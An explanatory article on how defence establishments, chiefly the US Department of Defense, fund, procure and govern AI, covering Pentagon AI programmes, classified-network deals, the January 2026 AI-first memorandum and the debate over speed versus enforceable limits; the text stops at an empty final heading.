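# How defence establishments engage with AI development and shape AI governance

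## What defence establishments are and how they came to work with AI companies

A defence establishment is a state's defence ministry, armed forces, military research agencies and signals-intelligence bodies (the agencies that intercept communications and protect the state's own), and their official advisers. Defence establishments paid for much of the early research in artificial intelligence. Private companies now build the most capable systems, and the armed forces mostly deal with them as buyers. They have unusual leverage because the state they serve also makes the laws the companies must follow.

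Most of the public record is American. In September 2025 President Trump signed an order that made "Department of War" a secondary title for the US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Officials now use the newer name, but only Congress can change the legal one. A year after that order, Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and some offices have changed their names to match. Vincent's *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) points out that the second order doesn't change existing regulation or mark a technical milestone.

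### Who does what

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has no laboratories of its own, so it pays universities and companies to do research that may well fail. One of its AI programmes gives researchers 18 months to show whether a new idea is feasible, and DARPA aims to start each project within three months of announcing the call for proposals.

DARPA concentrates on technology that only the military wants. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which the Pentagon opened in Silicon Valley in 2015, looks for products that companies have already built and helps the armed forces buy them. Secretary Pete Hegseth set out this division of labour in the Department of War's January 2026 memo, *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage*. The memo also put DARPA, DIU and four other organisations under a single chief technology officer, Emil Michael,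 the under secretary for research and engineering.

One of those four is the Pentagon's central AI office. The Pentagon created it in 2022 as the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) by merging several older units, and renamed it the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, as Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) records. Its programmes and contracts carried on as before. The office buys AI for the whole department and runs the platforms the services share. It is also supposed to ensure that the armed forces use AI responsibly, but it has had few people for this work. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) describes an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress. The auditors found that the office had filled three of ten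 authorised posts for responsible AI by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 measures in the department's plan were still incomplete in April.

The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems. General Paul Nakasone, then its director, announced an AI security centre in September 2023. The centre looks for weaknesses in AI systems and develops security practices with companies and universities, according to the NSA's page *Super Intelligence Security Center*, which is the centre's new name. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House executive order of 2 June 2026, also gave the agency a say over civilian AI by making its director responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model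 at or near the highest level of capability of its time, and it is covered if its cyber abilities exceed a threshold that the government sets through classified tests. Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence.

The Pentagon gets advice from outsiders through advisory boards. The Defense Innovation Board, which dates from 2016, had members such as Michael Bloomberg and Eric Schmidt. Schmidt chaired it for a time while sitting on the board of Google's parent company. The older Defense Science Board mostly wrote studies of particular problems for Congress and military leaders. Both boards could only advise, but the Pentagon adopted some of the Innovation Board's larger ideas, including a move to cloud computing and a set of ethics principles for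 military AI (Washington Technology, *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding*, 2026). In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the two boards to merge.

Other states divide the work differently. In China, the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the armed forces, directs military research, and a policy called military-civil fusion draws civilian firms and universities into it. Britain's Ministry of Defence set up a Defence AI Centre in 2022. The British counterpart to the NSA is GCHQ. NATO runs a start-up accelerator called DIANA (Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic). In 2025 it also bought an AI platform for its command from the American company Palantir.

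### Funding, buying and setting conditions

A defence establishment can engage with AI in three ways, and most of the bodies just described do more than one of them.

A defence establishment can fund research before any product exists. Much of this is ordinary science, which the researchers publish. Hegseth's memo says basic research must stay open to wide scientific exchange, but calls for protecting and sometimes classifying the technology that comes out of it.

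The Pentagon can buy commercial products, either as they are or after the developer has adapted them. For prototypes, it often uses an other transaction agreement, a type of contract that is exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. Those rules prescribe in detail how officials must run competitions and check a supplier's costs, and companies that have never sold to the government tend to find them slow and expensive to follow. If the prototype works and companies competed for the original agreement, the Pentagon can go straight to a production contract with the same firm.

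Where the product will run matters as much as the contract. The military keeps secret information on classified networks, which are separate from the public internet. The Pentagon grades its cloud systems by "impact level". Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified data. Level 6 covers information classified up to secret, and level 7 covers highly restricted data, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). A chatbot cleared only for level 5 can help draft a logistics plan from unclassified records, but nobody may paste a secret intelligence report into it.

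Finally, defence establishments set conditions. Some bind the armed forces themselves, such as the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, updated in January 2023, and the ethics principles it adopted in 2020. Others apply to suppliers. Most AI developers have a usage policy that sets out what customers may do with a model. An "any lawful use" clause in a contract lets the government use the model for anything the law allows, even if the developer's policy forbids it. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy instructs officials to write such language into contracts, and it omits the ethics principles (Defense One, 2026). Some conditions also apply to developers who may never sell to the military, as the June 2026 order could.

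### Office work, decision support and weapons

"Military AI" covers uses that have little in common. Most of the people involved probably use it for office work. Soldiers and civilian staff use chatbots to summarise documents, fill in travel forms and find their way through regulations. The Army has a chatbot for recruiters that identifies which waiver an applicant needs. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, an officer says an agent (a program that carries out a task in several steps) built by their team cut one cyber workflow in the 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15.

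A decision-support system sorts information or proposes options, such as targets, for a person to decide on. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built. It combines intelligence from many sources and gives commanders a common picture of the battlefield.

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. It does not need a frontier model or anything like one. Some naval guns have for decades had an automatic mode that can shoot down incoming missiles.

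AI companies use these distinctions when they say what they will and won't sell. Under its published principles of July 2026, OpenAI accepts defence work but bars the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", as Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. The categories are less clear-cut than their definitions suggest. Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the technology company Broadcom, described to MeriTalk a hypothetical case in which a logistics office loads maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment records into an AI system and asks which units will have trouble in the next 60 days. Each file is routine, but the answer would give an enemy valuable information about where the force is weak that no single file contained.

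### From research grants to classified networks

DARPA began funding AI in 1963. J.C.R. Licklider, a programme manager in its computing office, gave money to Project MAC at MIT and a similar project at Stanford, where researchers worked on problems such as proving mathematical theorems by machine, according to Defense Media Network. The programs of that time followed rules that people had written. DARPA (2018) concedes that these programs were fragile, and takes some credit for the shift in the 1990s to machine learning, in which software finds statistical patterns in large amounts of data. This is the agency's account of its own record, but the leading American AI laboratories of the early decades, at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, did depend heavily on its grants.

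From 1983 to 1993 DARPA ran a more ambitious effort, the Strategic Computing Program, which aimed to produce machine intelligence for uses such as a self-driving army vehicle and an assistant for fighter pilots. Roland and Shiman (2002) tell its history in *Strategic Computing*, which they researched largely under a DARPA contract that ended before they had finished. In 2018 the agency announced another $2 billion for AI over several years, but by then much of the leading work had moved to companies with more data and computing power than the military's own laboratories.

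The Pentagon had already begun approaching those companies. In April 2017 Deputy Secretary Robert Work set up the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven. American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, and Maven was to supply software to detect and label objects in the footage, such as vehicles and people. Google took on part of the image recognition. When the news spread inside the company in early 2018, several thousand employees signed a letter asking it to leave the project, and some resigned. Google's management replied that the software only flagged images for people to review and had no offensive purpose. The protesters thought this distinction would not last, since the same labels could help someone choose what to strike. In June 2018 Google said it would let the contract expire the following year. It also published AI principles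 promising not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that breaks international norms.

Maven continued without Google. Palantir took over much of the work, and the Maven Smart System grew out of it. Google continued to do other work for the military, which its principles explicitly allowed. In 2022 it joined Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle on a large Pentagon cloud contract.

The bans lasted a few years more. OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted those words but kept a rule against using its models to harm people or develop weapons. Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors in November 2024. Google removed its promise on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, and two of its senior executives argued at the time that democracies should lead in AI amid global competition.

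Contracts with the developers of frontier models followed quickly. On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, though actual payments can be far lower. The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows" for combat commands, intelligence and administration (CDAO 2025). The Pentagon had listed OpenAI's award a month earlier as a prototype under an "other transaction" agreement.

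In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal through which more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors can use commercial models for unclassified work. Google's Gemini was the first model available. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were added on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

The portal has many users, but officials have not always counted them the same way. In June 2026 Michael said that 1.5 million people out of 3.5 million were using AI "every day", up from 80,000 AI users in December, according to DefenseScoop (2026). In its press releases, the Pentagon had instead counted everyone who had ever used the portal. Michael's starting figure is also hard to reconcile with the 700,000 users that NIPRGPT, an earlier Air Force chatbot, had already attracted. The Air Force closed NIPRGPT that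 December to make way for GenAI.mil, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* reports. In late September a top Pentagon official said that the portal had more than 2 million users in one week, according to Graham's (2026) *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. This latest figure, which would be around 60 per cent of the workforce, is more informative because it covers a fixed period, but it does not measure how much people used the portal or whether their work improved.

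On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to deploy their AI on classified networks, at impact levels 6 and 7. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that it added an eighth, Oracle, a few hours later. The first seven were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* describes the purpose as "lawful operational use" and says that a range of suppliers will keep the military from depending on any one of them.

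The eight companies supply different things. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle provide the secure cloud systems that models run on. Nvidia offers its open Nemotron models, which the military can inspect and modify. Reflection, a start-up that also works on open models, had not released one when it signed, according to TechSpot.

Anthropic is missing from the list, although its Claude models had been among the few available on classified systems. After a dispute over the company's limits on how its models could be used, the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk, which shuts a supplier's products out of certain government systems and contracts. A federal judge ruled in August 2026 that the designation was illegal.

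People who agree on this history draw three different conclusions. Some want the United States and its allies to adopt military AI as fast as possible, because they expect rivals to do so and fear falling behind. Others accept military AI but want limits on it that someone outside the chain of command can enforce. A third group thinks AI companies and researchers should refuse some or all military work, and that states should ban certain weapons.

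## The case for adopting military AI as fast as possible

Supporters of rapid adoption think the United States is in a race to put AI into its armed forces, and that moving slowly is more dangerous than fielding imperfect systems. Hegseth made this official policy in a January 2026 memorandum. The reasoning is older than that, and a reader can accept some of its steps without accepting the rest.

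### The argument from decision speed

Before a force can strike a target, someone has to find it, confirm what it is, choose a weapon and get permission to use it. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018, described this process in *AI and Warfare*, a chapter of its 2021 final report. The commission wrote that data from a sensor usually passes through a series of people to a ship, aircraft or gun that can fire, and it expected AI to automate some of the stages in between.

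American forces have since done this on a large scale. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, commander of Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, said AI tools had cut work that once took hours or days to seconds. According to DefenseScoop, he added that people still made the final decision on what to shoot. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that in the first 24 hours of the campaign, Cooper's command used Anthropic's Claude, running through the Maven Smart System, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets. The paper puts the tempo at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

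Proponents then argue that the faster side wins. American officers often describe combat as a loop in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. A side that completes the loop first can leave its opponent reacting to a situation that has already changed. In their foreword to *Offset-X Evolved* (2025), by Lyons, Ryseff and colleagues, Eric Schmidt and Ylli Bajraktari argue that this loop is moving from human speed to machine speed. They write that no commander could personally direct a battle with a million drones or absorb all the information that modern sensors collect.

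They also use "speed" to mean how quickly a force improves its software and tactics. They argue that a military that can revise both overnight will crush one that has to wait years for its procurement system. But an army could update its software every week and still take its time over each strike, so evidence that quick adaptation wins wars does not show that quick targeting does.

Advocates also point to rivals. NSCAI's *Final Report* warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade, although analysts disagree about how far the two countries are really racing. The report also argued that human operators will be unable to keep up with drone swarms or AI-run cyber attacks without machines of their own. This argument about speed is probably the strongest part of the case. Navies accepted the same reasoning when they gave some of their guns an automatic mode.

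Finally, a force that falls behind in adopting AI loses more of its own people if war comes, and a rival that expects to win is harder to deter. The armed forces can't count on catching up later. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, found that a major war with a country like China would remove many of the obstacles to adoption, but perhaps too late for the changes to matter. Some industrial problems take time to solve even with plenty of money.

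Lyons and colleagues illustrate the danger with a fictional war over Taiwan in 2027, which the United States loses. Chinese drone swarms and cyber attacks play a large part, but so do worn-out American ships and aircraft, Asian partners that refuse to let the United States use their bases, and years of Chinese pressure that Washington treated as unrelated incidents. Faster adoption of AI would fix only some of these problems, and a scenario written to illustrate the authors' view is not evidence for it.

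### From the commission to Palantir

Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, who had set up Project Maven, was its vice-chair. Its 15 members also included Safra Catz, then chief executive of Oracle, and Andrew Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud business. Both companies sell computing services to the Pentagon.

The commission warned that the armed forces could lose their technical advantage within ten years, and wanted them "AI-ready" by 2025. That meant shared digital infrastructure, staff with basic digital skills and more flexible buying. It told senior officials to accept more uncertainty and risk in pursuing new technology. It also wanted more capacity for testing, senior officials in charge of responsible AI, and a public commitment that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. It reasoned that if AI systems often failed, commanders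 would not adopt them and Congress would not pay for them.

After the commission finished its work, Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project. Its paper *Offset-X Evolved* proposes building American strategy around sensors, AI and autonomous machines. It recommends that the Pentagon set aside at least 1 per cent of its budget as flexible money for innovation, and spend more on technologies that are still improving quickly. It argues that each small improvement to established weapons, such as tanks and fighter aircraft, now costs more than the last.

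In April 2026 Palantir posted 22 points from a book by its chief executive, Alex Karp, and its head of corporate affairs, Nicholas Zamiska. Karp and Zamiska argue that the atomic age is ending and that AI will be the basis of the next era of deterrence (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures 'harmful' and 'middling'*). They say Silicon Valley owes a "moral debt" to the country that helped to create it, and that its companies should build AI weapons even if employees protest, because America's adversaries won't stop to debate the matter. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told reporters in March that the United States had already "lost deterrence" (Semafor, 2026, *Palantir CTO says US has 'lost deterrence'*). Sankar believes that the ability to produce weapons quickly deters an enemy more than the size of the stockpile does, and that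 AI can help rebuild that ability (Fox News).

Palantir sells the Maven Smart System, so it would profit from the policy its executives recommend. That is a reason to check their claims about rivals and performance against other sources, though it does not make the claims false.

### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

Hegseth's six-page memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), orders the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The Pentagon is to do this by experimenting with leading commercial models, clearing away internal rules, and exploiting American strengths in computing, private capital and data from two decades of military operations. Seven "pace-setting projects" are meant to demonstrate the approach.

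| Project | Area | What it is to deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Combat | A competition in which elite units and technology developers try out new ways of fighting with and against AI, and expand the ones that work |
| Agent Network | Combat | AI agents that help commanders manage a battle, from planning a campaign to the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it |
| Ender's Foundry | Combat | Better AI simulations, with lessons passing quickly between simulation, software development and operations |
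| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | A way to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | A change in deterrence from fixed postures to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results" |
| GenAI.mil | Administration | Leading commercial models for three million military and civilian staff, at all classification levels |
| Enterprise Agents | Administration | A tested method for building and deploying agents that do office work |

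Some of these descriptions are vague. Breaking Defense called Project Grant the most mysterious of the seven, and suggested that Open Arsenal may refer to rapidly updating weapons software to counter newly discovered enemy equipment.

Each project has one accountable leader, who reports every month to the deputy secretary and to Emil Michael, the chief technology officer. Hegseth wanted a first demonstration to users within six months, by July. Every military department, combatant command and defence agency had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own that would follow the same model.

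The remaining orders deal with what the projects need. Each part of the Pentagon had 30 days to hand over a catalogue of its data. The central AI office can order any of this data released to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security rules, and an office that refuses has seven days to justify the refusal to Michael. The Pentagon is also to expand its computing capacity, from large data centres to equipment in the field, drawing on private investment. The AI office must arrange for new commercial models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of their public release. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review.

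A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. Hegseth's memorandum lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers", along with contracting, hiring and the security approvals that software needs before it can run on a military network. The Pentagon's ethics principles and its directive on autonomous weapons are department policy rather than statute, and the memorandum does not expressly exempt them from waiver.

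In the memorandum's best-known line, Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how far an AI system does what its developers and users intend, but the memorandum doesn't define the word or estimate either risk. Hegseth tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". That may be sensible for a chatbot that helps with travel forms, where mistakes do little harm, but the same sentence also covers agents that help to select targets, where the balance could easily be different.

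### The moral argument

Hegseth presents speed as a duty to the troops. Three days after signing the memorandum, he said in a speech at SpaceX (*Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, Department of War) that parents of those who serve expect the country to arm their sons and daughters now, not in ten years.

Advocates also argue that AI can spare civilians. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) expected it to reduce accidental harm by identifying targets more accurately. In January 2021 its vice chairman, Robert Work, predicted that autonomous weapons would make fewer mistakes than humans in battle and called exploring them a "moral imperative" (Dastin and Dave, 2021, *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons*). If he is right, refusing the technology would also lead to avoidable deaths. The commission therefore opposed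 a global ban on autonomous weapons. But in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* it said the humanitarian benefit depends on proper design, testing and use, and warned that unchecked use worldwide could cause unintended escalation.

The argument depends on the system being more accurate than the people whose work it replaces, and on commanders using the time they save to take more care. In the latest public test of Maven's object recognition, from 2024, it was less accurate than human analysts. An officer who can assess a target in seconds may use the saved time to check it again, or to assess more targets.

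### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that speed usually decides wars. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND Corporation study by Burdette and colleagues (2026), advises the US military to use AI for mass, deception, cyber resilience and "mission command", in which junior officers choose how to carry out their commander's intent. Even *Offset-X Evolved* observes that numbers remain decisive in Ukraine, where both sides use millions of drones a year, and that minefields, trenches and drones have often favoured the defender. The number of targets struck in Iran shows how fast American forces could work, but not that their speed decided the outcome.

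Advocates can answer that large numbers and good deception also depend on quick adaptation, because a drone design that works this month may fail the next. This argument is stronger than the one about machine-speed decisions, but it makes broad integration the priority. Kane and Chaudhry, who support wider adoption, argue that integrating a technology broadly matters more in military competition than fielding the most advanced system first. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) likewise treats the spread of AI through the force as decisive. That spread requires trained staff, usable data and systems that people trust, and a waiver can't provide any of these.

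The Pentagon has also made such promises before. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* quotes the founders of Project Maven as saying in 2017 that the department had to "move much faster" on AI. The commission set 2025 as the deadline for readiness. The Biden administration published an AI adoption strategy in November 2023, and a senior official, Michael Horowitz, credited changes in strategy and organisation with improving the department's ability to field AI (Clark, *DOD Increases AI Capacity Through Strategy, Alignment*).

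Hegseth's defenders can reply that this strategy has named leaders and fixed dates, and that AI use has grown, on GenAI.mil and in the Iran campaign. The Pentagon has had more trouble meeting the dates. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the Pentagon launched Agent Network with three regional commands on 25 June, but Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed its July deadline for first demonstrations and had made no statement on the projects' status. The 30-day rule for new models also looks hard to meet. In a mid-2026 survey that Kane and Chaudhry cite, no Pentagon decision-maker reported getting a security approval in under six months.

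A third complaint is that the memorandum leaves out ethics. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that it has no detailed guidance on the laws of war, congressional oversight or coordination with allies. The memorandum's passage on "responsible AI" is mostly about removing diversity policies and suppliers' restrictions. Hegseth answered in the speech that responsible AI means truthful systems that the department uses securely and within the law. The board cannot waive statutes. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), a presidential memorandum of June 2026 also calls for fielded systems to be robust and controllable.

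That answer covers deliberate lawbreaking better than it covers mistakes. An officer can follow every legal procedure and still approve a strike on the wrong building because the software misidentified it. Some of the legal safeguards are also not in place. In its defence act for 2026, Congress authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and an oversight subcommittee for military AI. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon had set up none of them by August, after all three deadlines had passed.

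Weak testing is a problem even for someone who cares only about speed, because soldiers tend to avoid systems they don't trust. Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office by about half in May 2025. The cut may slow the adoption it was supposed to help, which is what the commission had feared in 2021. The Carnegie Endowment recommends modernising testing and oversight instead of removing them. Kane and Chaudhry agree with Hegseth that many of the old barriers needed to be removed, and would speed up the security approvals that software needs before it can run on a network. They would keep a separate, independent check on whether a model does what its supplier claims, and wouldn't allow a model to be used in targeting until it had passed that check.

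## The case for military AI under enforceable limits

Many people who want the armed forces to use AI also want limits that don't depend on the good will of whoever is in command. They want independent testing before troops rely on a system, legal review, a named person who is accountable for what the system does, and a ban on a few uses. British defence officials, several US senators, former Pentagon officials, civil-liberties lawyers and some AI companies hold versions of this view. They agree more on why limits are needed than on who should set them.

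### Why supporters of military AI want limits

A bad system endangers the people who use it. In June 2026 Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about a coming revision of the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons, warning that hurried changes could put American troops and allies at risk (Gallego, 2026). His office published six questions for the Pentagon, including how the new rules would prevent friendly fire (Senator Gallego's office, 2026).

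*The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center at New York University, gives examples of such failures. American start-ups sent AI-powered drones to Ukraine that struggled to fly as far as advertised or carry enough cargo, and Russian jamming could disable their software. During an exercise off California, the US Navy had so much trouble coordinating its drone boats that it called a safety halt. Anduril, which had supplied the software for boats built by another company, said it later fixed the problem. These are familiar engineering faults, so they are a good argument for testing but weaker evidence on whether any use should be off limits.

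Soldiers also need to know when to trust a system. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same thing as operationally effective AI, because troops will have to decide when to switch it on. Someone who doesn't know how often a system fails may ignore correct outputs or follow wrong ones. The Army's augmented-reality headset shows the risk of consulting users too late. A 2022 audit found that officials had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers would be comfortable wearing it. By 2023 the programme had cost about $1.5 billion, and most soldiers who tried the headset had reported at least one physical impairment, according to Toh and Ayoub.

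The laws of war already require some of what this camp asks for. They forbid attacking civilians and using weapons that can't be aimed at a specific military target. An attacker must take feasible precautions to verify a target, and must not strike if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander can hardly make that judgement with a tool whose error rate nobody has measured. But these laws don't specify how much testing is enough, and they barely address domestic surveillance.

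Finally, a democracy's armed forces need public consent. The cover note to the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) says it is important to assure Parliament, the public and the ministry's own staff that the armed forces are adopting AI safely. The ministry offers no evidence that support would fall without rules, but the protests at Google over Project Maven show that a supplier can lose the consent of its own employees.

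### American rules since 2020

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, which the Defense Innovation Board had recommended. The U.S. Department of Defense's *A Closer Look* and AQMEN's *US Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reproduce the wording, which comes to this:

- **Responsible:** staff use appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for how they develop and use AI.
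- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** the relevant staff understand how a system works, and its methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit.
- **Reliable:** every system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests it for those uses throughout its life.
- **Governable:** the department can detect unintended consequences, and can disengage or switch off a system that misbehaves.

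A requirement that military AI be "reliable" means testing it for each use. A team that had tested a model for sorting maintenance records would have to test it again before using it to rank targets.

The principles are not law, but the Pentagon can write them into directives and contracts, as it did in its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. It had less success with suppliers. In 2021 the Defense Innovation Unit turned the principles into guidelines, with worksheets for companies to fill in. Toh and Ayoub report that the unit's review a year later found contractors leaving out even basic details of how their algorithms worked. The Pentagon lacked the staff and tools to check, so it depended on the companies to monitor themselves. The unit took the guidelines off its website in 2025.

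A 2021 Pentagon memo added six "tenets" on matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring. For its October 2026 review, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) asked officials about 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, but four said their project's requirements were not aligned with them, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that the tenets are in a memo and not a department instruction. Ten projects are too few to show how common these gaps are, and some were at an early stage.

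President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, of October 2024, went further because it banned some uses outright. Under the framework that accompanied it, national security agencies could not use AI for purposes that included:

- tracking people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech
- inferring a person's religion, ethnicity or political identity from biometric data alone
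- estimating civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff
- making the final decision on a person's immigration status
- removing human control over actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

Agencies had to assess and test other "high-impact" uses, such as classifying someone as a terrorist, and reduce the risk of bias. The memorandum did not cover autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, which have their own directive, but it apparently covered software that identifies targets.

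Toh and Ayoub think these safeguards were weak. The rules were the strictest in America, but they left agencies largely to police themselves. An agency's chief AI officer could waive the testing requirements for a year if they would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", and could renew the waiver indefinitely. The ban on inferring people's emotions had an exception for any "lawful and justified reason". Agencies kept a list of their high-impact uses but didn't have to show it to Congress.

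President Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum and its associated guidance on 5 June 2026. The White House said the memorandum had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". Its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, meaning that someone can monitor and correct them. It makes commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties, and forbids agencies to use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance.

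Opinions differ on how much the order changed. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, where he and Nguyen give separate assessments, the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz sees "more continuity than change". The privacy group EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the order pays "lip service" to civil liberties without telling agencies how to protect them. Horowitz is right about testing and accountability, which both presidents' texts require. But the published order has no equivalent of the earlier bans on untested casualty estimates or on removing people from nuclear decisions, and its surveillance rule covers only what is already unlawful. It left the details to a governance policy, due within 90 days, and a classified annex.

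Trump's order therefore now governs AI in American national security, and Biden's list of prohibited uses has no force. The Pentagon has not withdrawn its 2020 principles. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* (2026) shows that the GAO treats them as current, although the Pentagon has moved their announcement to a "historical collection" on its website. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, says that relying exclusively on AI calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the doctrine does not supply them.

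### British and NATO rules

Britain's Ministry of Defence published five principles for AI in 2022: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. "Human centricity" means assessing a system's good and bad effects on people throughout its life, according to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022). In November 2024, the ministry turned the principles into detailed instructions in a directive called JSP 936.

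The directive comes closer than the American principles to naming who is responsible. Each part of the ministry, from the Army to the company that makes Britain's nuclear warheads, has a senior officer for responsible AI. Every year this officer submits a statement, backed by auditable evidence, on whether the organisation is following the rules. The officers don't test or certify systems themselves, and they report inside the ministry. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), which summarises their first statements, describes the work as still at a "formative stage".

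JSP 936 is in force, but some officials want to loosen the policy behind it. Since 2022 Britain has promised "context-appropriate human involvement" when weapons select and attack targets. *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* (Financial Times, 2026) reported that ministers were re-examining this promise and that some officials favoured letting machines choose targets in exceptional circumstances. *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026), by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, says the ministry has also replaced its AI ethics panel with an "expert advisory group" and exempted a new £100 million AI task force from some standard controls. The defence minister Luke Pollard has repeated the promise of human involvement in a parliamentary answer, summarised in UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*.

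NATO adopted six principles in October 2021 and kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. They are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They closely resemble the American list, except that NATO makes compliance with national and international law a separate principle. NATO can't punish a member that ignores them, so their effect depends on national rules such as JSP 936.

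### Limits set by the developers

Some AI companies sell to the military but prohibit certain uses. Anthropic prohibits fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but that such weapons might one day be vital to national defence. He objected to mass domestic surveillance because it is incompatible with democratic values. Better technology could therefore remove the objection to autonomous weapons, but would probably make the objection to surveillance more serious.

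OpenAI's published principles bar the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. When the company announced its agreement for classified networks in February 2026, it also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The AI principles Google adopted in February 2025 are looser. They list no forbidden applications, but they commit the company to appropriate human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

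Anthropic's and OpenAI's lists of excluded uses look similar, but an exclusion has little effect until someone decides what counts as "directing" a weapon or as "mass" surveillance. The Pentagon and Anthropic have fought in court over who makes the final decision.

### Objections and replies

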